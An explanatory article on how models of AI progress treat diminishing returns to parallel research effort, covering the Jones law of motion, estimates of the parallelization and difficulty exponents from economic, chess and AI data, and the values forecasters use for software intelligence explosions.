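# Diminishing returns to parallel research effort in models of AI progress: how they are measured, and in what units

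## What do these models say about research effort and progress?

Models of AI progress are small systems of equations that relate AI research effort to how fast AI systems improve. Their core equation comes from the economics of growth, where it relates the number of researchers to how fast productivity rises. Modelers use it mainly to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves.

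The effect of adding researchers depends heavily on how well research divides among many workers. An AI company can copy a trained system and run as many copies at once as its chips allow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a workforce this could provide. OpenAI's chips can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (short fragments of text) a day. Models working on a benchmark of AI research tasks produce about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. That gives a workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, provided that AI systems with expert skill cost no more to run than today's systems do. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. A ten-thousandfold increase in the research workforce would probably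 speed up research by far less than ten thousand times, and the equations are a way to work out how much less.

### The law of motion

The version that matters most here comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025); Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. It has two lines:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

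R = L^α · C^(1−α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| S | software: everything that improves AI apart from more computing power (algorithms, data, training methods, tools around the model) | grows |
| dS/dt | the amount by which software improves per unit of time | follows from the rest |
| L | research labour, human or artificial | grows |
| C | computing power for experiments | fixed |
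| R | research input, the combination of L and C | grows |
| α | labour share: the weight of thinking, as against experiments | 0.5 |
| λ | parallel-effort exponent | 0.6 |
| β | difficulty exponent | 0.25 |
| a | a constant that sets the units and the starting pace | drops out |

The example values are Forethought's median guesses, and later sections discuss where the 0.6 comes from. The second line combines labour and experiments by multiplication. With α at 0.5, a company that loses half its computing power can make up for it by doubling its labour. Multiplying labour and experiments is a strong assumption, because it means that enough labour can compensate for any shortage of experiments.

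It helps to divide the first line by S:

(dS/dt) / S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The left side is now the proportional rate of improvement, say 5% a month. Below, "pace of progress" means this rate. A constant pace is therefore exponential growth, and an acceleration means the percentage rises.

In an equation built from powers, each exponent is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in the output that follows from a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If λ is 0.6, one doubling of research input produces 0.6 doublings of the pace of progress, which multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

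But research input includes computing power as well as labour, and copying an AI researcher does not copy the chips for its experiments. Substituting the second line into the first gives labour the exponent λ times α. Forethought calls this product p, the labour elasticity of progress. It is the number of times the pace doubles when only the number of researchers doubles. In the worked example p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A workforce 10,000 times as large multiplies it by 10,000^0.3, or about 16. If p were 0.6, the same workforce would multiply it by about 250. Much of the disagreement about very fast AI progress is about the value of p.

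The law goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of growth through research, most notably Paul Romer's (1990), implied that an economy with more researchers should have a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and he modified Romer's model to fit. His growth theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors set outside the model, such as population growth. Romer's model is the special case of the law with λ = 1 and β = 0. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it "the Jones law of motion" and note that Jones applied it to the productivity of a whole economy; others later applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine.

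Most papers use A instead of S, and many write the exponent on S as φ, so that φ = 1 − β. With β at 0.25, φ is 0.75. Because this is positive, each advance makes the next absolute step easier, but the next proportional step still gets harder. But *GATE* (2025), a model of the effects of AI automation, uses φ for β itself.

### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Both λ and β lower the yield of extra research, and it is easy to run them together.

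The exponent λ describes the effect of researchers working at the same time. Two teams may unknowingly try the same idea, or one may have to wait for another's result, which economists call "stepping on toes". In the worked example, a laboratory that doubles both its computing power and its staff, from 100 researchers to 200, increases its pace by 52%. If it later reverses the expansion, the added crowding penalty disappears. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) allows any positive value of λ, and a value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

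The exponent β describes how progress gets harder as improvements accumulate. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort, however few people are working at once. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Jones reports that chip density grew at a steady 35% a year for decades, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose to 18 times its early-1970s level. He converts this into a β of about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole he gets about 3, assuming λ is 1, so by this measure returns to research diminished much more slowly in chips than in the wider economy.

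With β at 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the pace that a given research input can sustain to 2^(−0.25), or 84%, of what it was. This loss is permanent because the easy ideas have already been found, so reducing the number of researchers does not reverse it.

In these models, making researchers faster avoids the crowding penalty that comes with adding more of them. An AI researcher may think and work faster than a human one, and modellers treat this serial speed separately from the number of researchers working at once. Someone who works twice as fast completes twice as many steps in a row, without adding a colleague whose work might overlap. Forethought therefore applies λ to the number of parallel workers but not to their speed. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, about 2.8, whereas the same researchers working thirty times as fast multiply it by 30^0.5, about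 5.5. (Forethought writes the first exponent as α^λ, but only α times λ gives 2.8.) Together the two changes give a factor of 15.

Together, the two changes amount to 900 times the labour. The same formula would give a factor of about 8 if all of that labour came from extra copies, and 30 if it all came from speed. A count of "researcher-equivalents" is therefore not enough to calculate the factor, because it doesn't separate copies from speed.

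### Closing the loop

The models described so far take the amount of research labour as given. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens when AI systems do all the research on AI while the stock of chips stays the same. Better software then provides more research labour, which improves the software further. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by software improvements alone. Holding the hardware fixed is artificial, but it isolates the part of the process that does not have to wait for more chips to be made.

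To close the feedback loop, the modeller must link S to L, which requires a unit for S. The usual unit is efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computing power required to train a system to a given level. By one simple measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A developer's effective compute is its actual computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. By the GPT-2 measure, the chips that trained a model in 2019 would provide 700 times as much effective compute in 2026. Forethought estimates that additional chips and better software together raise effective compute for training roughly tenfold a year.

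Now suppose that labour is proportional to software. The simplest reason is that an AI system which needs half the computing power to run can run in twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L by S in the law, and folding everything constant into one number, gives

pace = constant × S^(λα) × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λα−β)

The first power of S is the feedback from a growing workforce, reduced by crowding and by the fixed supply of experiments. The second is the growing difficulty of the work. As software improves, the pace rises if λα is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λα is smaller. Dividing by β turns the condition into a single number:

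r = λα / β, and progress accelerates if r > 1

In the worked example, r is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. After software doubles, further improvements are harder to find, so keeping the pace steady takes 2^(0.25/0.3) times as many researchers, or 78% more. The doubling supplies 100% more, so progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition by adding the elasticities of two feedback loops. Software affects its own improvement directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and through the labour it supplies, with elasticity λα in the notation used here. Acceleration requires the sum to exceed 1, which again means λα > β.

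People can look for r in historical data because it also has a meaning outside the loop. If humans supply the labour, their number grows by 10% a year, and computing power is fixed, software growth settles at the rate where the added researchers just offset the added difficulty. That rate is r times 10%, or 12% a year in the example, where r is 1.2. Forethought accordingly describes r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the workforce then grew at 12% as well, labour would be growing faster than the 10% that produced this software growth.

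The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and r and p together determine how quickly. After each doubling of software, the time to the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β−λα), or equivalently 2^(p(1/r−1)). In the worked example this factor is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. At that rate, progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start only after software has doubled about 66 times, which is an increase by a factor of nearly 10^20.

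Chan and colleagues use the same law but get very different results. They leave out experiment computing power, so r is λ/β, and take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01 from an average of estimates for three fields of AI research. This makes r about 1.4, close to the earlier 1.2, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before, and the tenfold acceleration arrives after eight or nine doublings instead of 66. Most of this difference comes from p. Raising r to 1.4 while leaving p at 0.3 would only reduce the 66 doublings to about 40. Forecasters who agree that diminishing returns will not stop an acceleration can therefore still disagree about whether it would be fast enough to notice.

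If r stays above 1, the model implies the absurd result that software becomes infinitely good on a definite date. This happens because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. In the worked example, reaching that date takes about 29 times as long as the first doubling. Forethought avoids this by placing a ceiling on how good software can get and lowering r by a constant amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. In a forecast that starts with r at 1.2, progress therefore speeds up for a while and then slows down.

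The weakest step is treating labour as proportional to software. This is straightforward when better software means a system needs less compute to run, so more copies can run on the same hardware. But software that makes a system more capable need not change the number of copies. Chan and colleagues keep the proportionality by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in step with capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the stricter claim that efficiency gains are "population growth for AI labor", and that a fixed population of automated researchers cannot generate exponential growth in a model of this type, just as a fixed human population cannot.

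Forethought deals with the difficulty by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. This makes labour proportional to software, but someone has to decide how many such doublings a real advance is worth. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of training efficiency at about six months and that of software, counted in parallel copies, at about three months, so this decision roughly doubles the measured rate of progress.

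## What can past data reveal about diminishing returns?

To estimate λ from past data, researchers need records of how much effort went into a technology and how much it improved. Usable records exist for a few fields, including the American economy, computer chess and parts of AI. In most of these fields, effort and improvement have both grown at fairly steady rates, which is enough to work out the ratio λ/β, but not λ or β separately.

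### Why steady growth gives only a ratio

In the law of motion, the pace of progress is a · R^λ · S^(−β). Suppose that research input R grows at a constant rate g_R and software S at a constant rate g_S. The first power then rises at the rate λ·g_R, and the second falls at the rate β·g_S. The pace stays constant only if the two cancel:

λ · g_R = β · g_S, and therefore λ/β = g_S / g_R

If research input doubles every year while software goes through 1.2 doublings a year, the ratio λ/β must be 1.2. A λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25 fits this record perfectly, and so does a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.75. Doubling effort raises the pace of progress by 23% with the first pair and 87% with the second, but in both cases a year of progress adds enough difficulty to cancel the gain. Further years of the same growth would not show which pair is right, because the two effects cancel every year.

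The two pairs make different predictions when effort stops growing steadily. Suppose research input suddenly becomes a thousand times as large and then goes on doubling every year as before. The first pair implies that software progress immediately becomes about 8 times as fast, and the second about 500 times. Both pairs imply that software eventually ends up about 4,000 times as good as it would otherwise have been (1000^1.2). But reaching half of that advantage takes about eight years under the first pair and less than a year and a half under the second, so a forecaster who knows only the ratio can predict the eventual gain from extra effort but not how long it would take.

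A sudden change in effort would therefore be very informative about λ. If a field's research input doubled overnight, the pace of progress would respond before software had time to improve, so the size of the response would depend on λ alone. Gradual but uneven changes provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Comparing fields can also help if effort surged in some but not others, assuming λ and β are the same in all of them. Data from many steadily growing fields would still reveal only their ratio. The cleanest method would be an experiment that assigns different amounts of effort at random, since in historical data people may have joined a field because it was already moving fast.

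### The American economy

The best-known estimates assume a value for λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research productivity, or growth per researcher, and find it falling sharply in every industry and product they examine. They estimate β at 3.1 for the whole economy, assuming λ is 1.

That assumption follows from what they measure. If research productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would always produce twice the growth, which is Romer's case of λ = 1 and β = 0. Dividing growth by the number of researchers tests this case directly, but it counts any crowding among researchers as a fall in productivity. There is also no obvious better value for λ, since, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, λ for the whole economy is hard to separate from the diminishing returns to technology itself. If λ were 3/4,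 keeping the ratio λ/β at 1/3.1, or 0.32, would lower the estimate of β to about 2.3.

Firm-level data suggest that crowding cannot fully explain the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 listed American firms across three decades. Research effort per firm rose by a factor of 3.8 on average, while research productivity, measured by growth in sales, fell by a factor of 9.2, so the growth rate of sales fell to about 40% of its earlier level. Even if λ were zero, meaning the added researchers contributed nothing, growth would have stayed the same. Its fall must come from growing difficulty or from something outside the equation, such as firms slowing down as they mature.

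Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents, λ and β, from Bloom and colleagues' yearly figures for the United States between 1948 and 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together over this period, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes the exponents hard to separate. A correlation of ρ reduces the useful sample for this purpose to roughly 1 − ρ² of its nominal size, so the 67 annual observations provide only about as much information as three. The best fit gives λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51). The ratio λ/β is estimated more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, once they exclude negative values of λ.

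That exclusion matters because a statistical test on the same data could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research effort drove American productivity must have independent reasons for believing it. The estimate of 0.32 for the economy also depends on the belief that research effort drove productivity.

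### Chess

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, provides better data. Erdil and colleagues measured its improvement by how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well, using 255 observations from 2013 onwards. They measured research input by the number of tests run per day on the project's shared platform, where contributors try out proposed changes. This number was much less closely correlated with the program's quality than the number of researchers was with American productivity, so they could estimate the exponents separately. They found a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), a β of 0.48 (0.07) and a ratio of 0.83 (0.15).

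The same data show that simply dividing efficiency growth by testing growth can be very misleading. Tests per day grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The division is valid only once growth is steady. At a ratio of 0.83, 23% growth in testing would eventually sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so the fitted model implies that much of the recorded progress came from a period when improvements were still easy to find.

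This is one of the few separate estimates of λ for software, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding people, because its input is a count of tests, which is closer to experiments than to researchers. The effect of testing on progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), though a model that ignores testing was only slightly worse at predicting the last fifth of the data. Erdil and colleagues also could not rule out that contributors ran more tests when the project looked promising. The usual remedy is to find something that changes effort without affecting progress in any other way, and they found no suitable candidate.

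### AI and other software

For most areas of software there is even less data, often only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference in these cases, starting from a broad range of plausible values (the prior) and narrowing it using the data. For computer vision, they use an estimate that training efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measure research input as the number of distinct authors who published on deep learning for vision.

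That one observation narrowed the central 90% of their distribution for λ/β from 0.027–37.5 to 0.82–2.42, with a median of 1.44. The range for λ narrowed only from 0.08–12.7 to 0.29–6.0, with a median of 1.41. Although that median is above 1, the range includes values low enough to imply severe crowding. The same caution applies to the λ of 1.40 behind Chan and colleagues' very fast acceleration.

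In 2025, in work for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied a similar method using counts of published papers as the input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes their estimates as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Among the AI fields, only the language-model estimate has an interval entirely above 1. Forethought got its value of 1.2 for r by adjusting the older computer-vision figure of 1.4, partly to account for gains in capability.

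The table includes three more fields from Erdil and colleagues: reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error; SAT solvers, programs for logical puzzles; and linear programming, a method for planning problems. Figures after "±" are standard errors, and ranges are 90% intervals.

| Field | Source | Research input | λ/β | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | researchers | 0.32 | 1 (assumed) |
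| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | researchers | 0.25 ± 0.06, if λ > 0 | 1.33 ± 0.82 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | tests per day | 0.83 ± 0.15 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | authors | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 2.14 (0.39–11.3) |
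| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | – |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | papers | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | – |

Most of the software fields have higher ratios than the economy as a whole, which is some reason to think that AI research has better returns than research in general. The estimates in the λ column support much weaker conclusions, because only the one for chess is precise enough to distinguish strong crowding from no crowding.

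### Patents and research spending

Economists have also tried to measure λ more directly by relating the number of patents to research spending, which avoids the need to follow a technology's level over decades. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects several such estimates for the United States. Pakes and Griliches (1984) found that a 1% increase in research spending went with 0.56% more patents. Hall and colleagues (1988) got between 0.16 and 0.34, depending on the method, and Kortum (1993) got between 0.12 and 0.3. Doubling spending brings 47% more patents if λ is 0.56 and 12% more if it is 0.16.

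Studies that estimate a fuller equation for the production of ideas give similar numbers. The same collection includes estimates of 0.10 to 0.48 from Gong and colleagues (2004) for the United States and Germany, and 0.21 from Abdih and Joutz (2006). Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves (2020), a statistical review of many such studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

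A research budget pays for equipment as well as people, so these numbers are closer to λ than to p, the effect of adding researchers alone, but they measure both imperfectly. Patents differ enormously in value, and changes in patent law can change how many are granted even if research stays the same. Spending can also grow faster than real effort, because companies competing for the same researchers drive up wages. This would make the response to effort look weaker than it is.

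Comparisons of individual firms can also overstate or understate the gain to the whole field. A firm that expands may get more patents partly by beating rivals to the same inventions, in which case its gain exaggerates the field's. But other firms may learn from its discoveries, and its own patent count does not include that benefit.

The chess result and the patent studies suggest that λ is well below 1, though none of this evidence comes from AI researchers. It is at least a better basis for guessing λ than the median of 1.41 for computer vision, which rests on one observation and a broad prior.

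### The effect of growing computing power

The estimates above treat research input as a single quantity, but AI companies have increased their staff and computing power together. In a software intelligence explosion, computing power would stay fixed. Someone who credits all past progress to staff will therefore overestimate what staff can achieve without more computing power.

With research input split into labour and experiments, R = L^α · C^(1−α), steady growth requires

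λ · (α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C) = β · g_S

Dividing software growth by headcount growth then gives

g_S / g_L = (λα/β) · [1 + ((1−α)/α) · (g_C/g_L)]

The term λα/β is r, and the simple division overstates r by the factor in square brackets. If labour and computing power have equal weight and grew equally fast, that factor is 2. A measured ratio of 1.2 would then mean an r of 0.6, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

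Ho and Whitfill estimate that in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the company's spending on computing power grew at a continuous annual rate of 1.3, its staff at 0.85 and its training efficiency at 1.1, which means each at least doubled every year. They set the weight of labour at about one third because computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research budget, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its weight in production.

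Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold for acceleration. Dividing instead by the growth of both staff and computing power, weighted by their shares, gives a λ/β of about 0.96. With computing power fixed, r is only a third of that, or about 0.32, so dividing by staff growth alone overstates r by a factor of four.

Growth in paper counts may already reflect the use of more computing power, so the ratio of software growth to paper growth may be a fair estimate of λ/β. But an increase in researchers alone would have only a third of the effect. When Ho and Whitfill apply this correction, all their estimates fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to about 0.63.

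*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides by staff growth alone and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Its model explicitly leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions about that computing power, the central estimate would fall to about 0.27.

The correction may be too large. Companies' spending shares match the weights of the two inputs only if the companies divide their budgets well and the multiplicative formula is right. Forethought also argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them as software improved. In the most favourable case, each doubling of software doubles both the supply of labour and the number of useful experiments. The factor α then drops out, and the condition for acceleration depends on λ/β again, which is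 0.96 on Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. Whether this case is realistic depends partly on how often an idea that works in a small experiment also works in a full-sized system.

### Flawed records and the case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own estimates, partly because nobody knows exactly which research effort to count. A count of language papers leaves out work in computer vision, which inspired a technique used in the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research. They suspect that a broader measure of effort would have grown more slowly, which would raise the estimated returns.

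In medicine, the estimated decline in research productivity can depend heavily on how research is measured. Bloom and colleagues measured cancer research by the number of publications on cancer, which increased 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, and by the number on clinical trials, which increased 14.1-fold. For the same reduction in deaths, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 by the first measure and 4.8 by the second. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, a pattern that no constant positive value of β can produce.

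Software progress is just as hard to measure precisely. Forethought lists estimates in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition but every 25 days for the video game Dota. Even for language models, the estimate of eight months has a 95% interval of five to fourteen months, enough to change the ratio by a factor of nearly three. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for this period, so they assumed the rate was constant, although they think reasoning models may have raised it. That assumption removes the variation over time that could have helped separate λ from β.

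Their more basic objection is to the law of motion itself, which Jones devised for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Forecasters apply it to a workforce that might become thousands of times larger almost at once. The law doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a given time, so it allows enough researchers to make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in research input puts software a factor of ten ahead of schedule in under six days.

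Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research input can achieve at any moment. His equation avoids the implausible leap but is harder to estimate.

They therefore argue for experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much software progress they make. Other experiments could test how much progress comes from better training data, or how well algorithms developed on small systems work on large ones.

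Assigning computing budgets at random would help with the bias described above, but it would not be enough to measure λ. In the law of motion, the exponent on computing power is λ(1−α) and the exponent on labour is λα, so λ is their sum. An experiment that varied only computing power would estimate the first exponent. Estimating the second would require another experiment that varied the number of researchers. The groups would also need to be large enough for people to duplicate each other's work, because varying individual researchers' budgets cannot show the effect of duplication. Experiments with groups of this size are cheaper to arrange with AI agents.

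Ho and Whitfill accept that experiments also have limits. Testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires enough computing power to train a leading model, which only a few companies have. Better data would not fix a forecast based on the wrong equation, either.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also makes a case for measuring ordinary progress better. In its simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. However, this calculation assumes the law of motion and estimates the returns directly from ratios of growth rates. More precise efficiency data would narrow the range for r in such a model, but if growth stayed steady, they would still not determine λ.

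## What values do AI models use for parallel effort, and why?

Forecasters of AI progress mostly set λ between 0.4 and 0.7. None of these values comes from a measurement of AI research. Economists who have measured similar exponents in other kinds of research usually get lower values.

### Where the values come from

Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses 0.6. They write in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about this parameter, and they refer readers to the discussion that accompanies an earlier model, which Davidson built at the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website for that earlier model, where visitors can change the settings and see how the forecast changes. One setting, the "R&D parallelization penalty", has a confusing name because it is the exponent itself, so a higher number means a smaller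 penalty.

Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 for p, the effect of adding researchers alone, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. If α stays at 0.5, a p of 0.6 requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean no crowding. A p of 0.6 is easier to defend if labour makes up more than half of research input.

Davidson has also favoured a lower value. In an online discussion he gave 0.4 as his median, adding that little evidence pins it down. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has used 0.7, but in that discussion he put his median at about 0.55. He objected that a λ of 0.4 implies that a thousand average researchers achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4). He found it more believable that a thousand researchers match a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, although this follows from the same exponent. His doubt is therefore partly about using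 one exponent for teams of every size. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related argument that the available tools limit how much research effort a field can absorb at once.

Greenblatt has elsewhere described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he has heard of. He believes it comes from studies of software engineering but doesn't name any.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then surpass the best humans. It uses an exponent of about 0.5 for coding labour and another of 0.65 for computing power for experiments, since running more experiments at once also brings diminishing returns. Doubling the number of coders therefore counts as about 41% more labour, and doubling the computing power counts as about 57% more experiments.

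The broadest measurement comes from economics. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of how new knowledge responds to the resources used in research. The average was about 0.2, which means that doubling the resources produces only about 15% more new knowledge. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured resources by labour and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. They also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be representative.

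| Source | Exponent | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 0.6 | all research input, or copies only | judgement |
| AI Futures Project | about 0.5 | coding labour | judgement |
| AI Futures Project | 0.65 | experiment computing power | judgement |
| Greenblatt | 0.7, or about 0.55 | number of workers | judgement |
| Davidson, in discussion | 0.4 | unclear | judgement |
| Sequeira and Neves | about 0.2 | research resources, many fields | measured |
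| Erdil and colleagues | 0.39 | tests of a chess program | measured |

Anyone who uses 0.6 therefore needs a reason to think that AI research divides among many workers better than most research does. Greenblatt's suggested reason is that AI systems may coordinate much better than people do. That would justify a higher λ for AI workers than for human ones, but the models in the table use the same exponent for both.

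### What the exponent applies to

Davidson's 0.4 and Greenblatt's 0.55 may be estimates of different quantities. Greenblatt asked how many extra workers it takes to match faster ones. He came to suspect that Davidson's number also reflected the limited supply of computing power for experiments.

Forethought's own paper applies λ in two different places. In the law of motion, it applies to the whole research input:

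pace = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(−β)

When the paper estimates how much AI workers would speed up research, it applies λ only to the number of copies, N, before combining labour with computing power:

pace = a · (speed · N^λ)^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β)

The choice makes no difference to the value of extra copies, because N has the exponent λα either way. It does change the value of everything else. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the pace of progress rises by these factors:

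| Change | λ on the whole input | λ on copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many workers | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Workers twice as fast | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Twice the computing power for experiments | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Twice the workers and twice the computing power | 1.52 | 1.74 |

Forethought's main simulation keeps computing power constant and measures software in parallel copies, so for given values of p and r it gives the same results with either formula. But the choice affects what past data imply about r, because companies' computing power was growing quickly. If λ applies to copies only, steady growth requires

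λα · g_L + (1−α) · g_C = β · g_S

If the exponent λ applies only to copies, computing power is not penalised and accounts for more of the past progress. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with a labour share of one third, r is about 0.32 for any λ when the exponent applies to the whole input. When it applies only to copies, r is about 0.21 if λ is 0.6 and 0.15 if λ is 0.4. A modeller who switches to applying λ only to copies without re-estimating r will overstate the returns to research.

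The AI Futures Model penalises labour and computing power separately before combining them, so doubling both multiplies its research throughput by between 1.41 and 1.57. This is close to Forethought's 1.52 for doubling the whole input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has no labour term and uses λ as the exponent on experiment computing power. This simplification is reasonable if computing power is the main bottleneck, but hiring more researchers has no effect in such a model, so its λ doesn't measure how much less each researcher adds as more work in parallel.

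The economic estimates are ambiguous in the same way. A study that relates new knowledge to the number of researchers, but does not measure equipment separately, may be estimating something closer to p than to λ. If the average of 0.2 is an estimate of p, and α is 0.5, then λ is 0.4.

### Why speed beats numbers

An AI company with a fixed amount of computing power for running its AI researchers can run many of them slowly or a few of them quickly. Suppose it starts with N copies, which provide N^λ units of effective labour. It then makes each copy s times as fast and pays for this by running s times fewer of them:

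effective labour = s · (N/s)^λ = s^(1−λ) · N^λ

The company has the same number of working hours, but effective labour is s^(1−λ) times as large. If λ is 0.6, a tenth as many copies, each ten times as fast, supply 2.5 times as much effective labour. If λ is 0.4 they supply 4 times as much, and if λ is 1 there is no gain. The effect on the pace of progress is smaller, s^(α(1−λ)), because the experiments do not get faster. For a tenfold increase in speed, with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, progress is 1.6 times as fast.

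The derivation assumes that a copy running ten times as fast uses exactly ten times as much computing power, but it may use more. With λ at 0.6, the faster copies still produce more research than normal-speed copies from the same total computing power, as long as each one uses less than 46 times as much as a normal-speed copy (10^(1/0.6)).

The gap between hours worked and effective labour can be large. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that around the time AI fully automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. He counts these as a million human research scientists, which is correct for total hours worked. But if λ is 0.6, matching their effective labour would take about 13.6 million equally skilled researchers working at ordinary speed.

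The earlier example of 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, is Forethought's standard case for full automation. It speeds up progress by a factor of about 15 with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, and other values of λ change only the contribution from copies:

| λ | From 30 times as many | From 30 times the speed | Together | 900 times as many, no extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
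| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 | 30 |

Going from a λ of 0.4 to no crowding multiplies the combined result by less than three, because half of the increase in labour, measured in doublings, comes from speed, which crowding doesn't affect. If all the new labour came from copies, the same change would multiply the result by nearly eight. The labour share, α, matters as much. If α is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and λ is 0.6, the 30-by-30 workforce speeds up progress by a factor of about 6 instead of 15.

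Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which the 30-by-30 workforce was described to five researchers from leading AI companies. The researchers thought that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, a five-fold overall speed-up means software progress about 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

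Each of these answers implies a value of λ once α is fixed. With α at 0.5, a factor of 10 implies a λ of about 0.35 and a factor of 28 implies about 0.96. With α at one third, even the factor of 10 requires a λ slightly above 1. Five people's guesses about an unfamiliar situation are weak evidence, and these are compatible with almost any λ a modeller might choose.

Forethought's simulations use a median initial speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Forethought deliberately chose a median below what most of its methods gave, partly because less capable AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

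### The slow company

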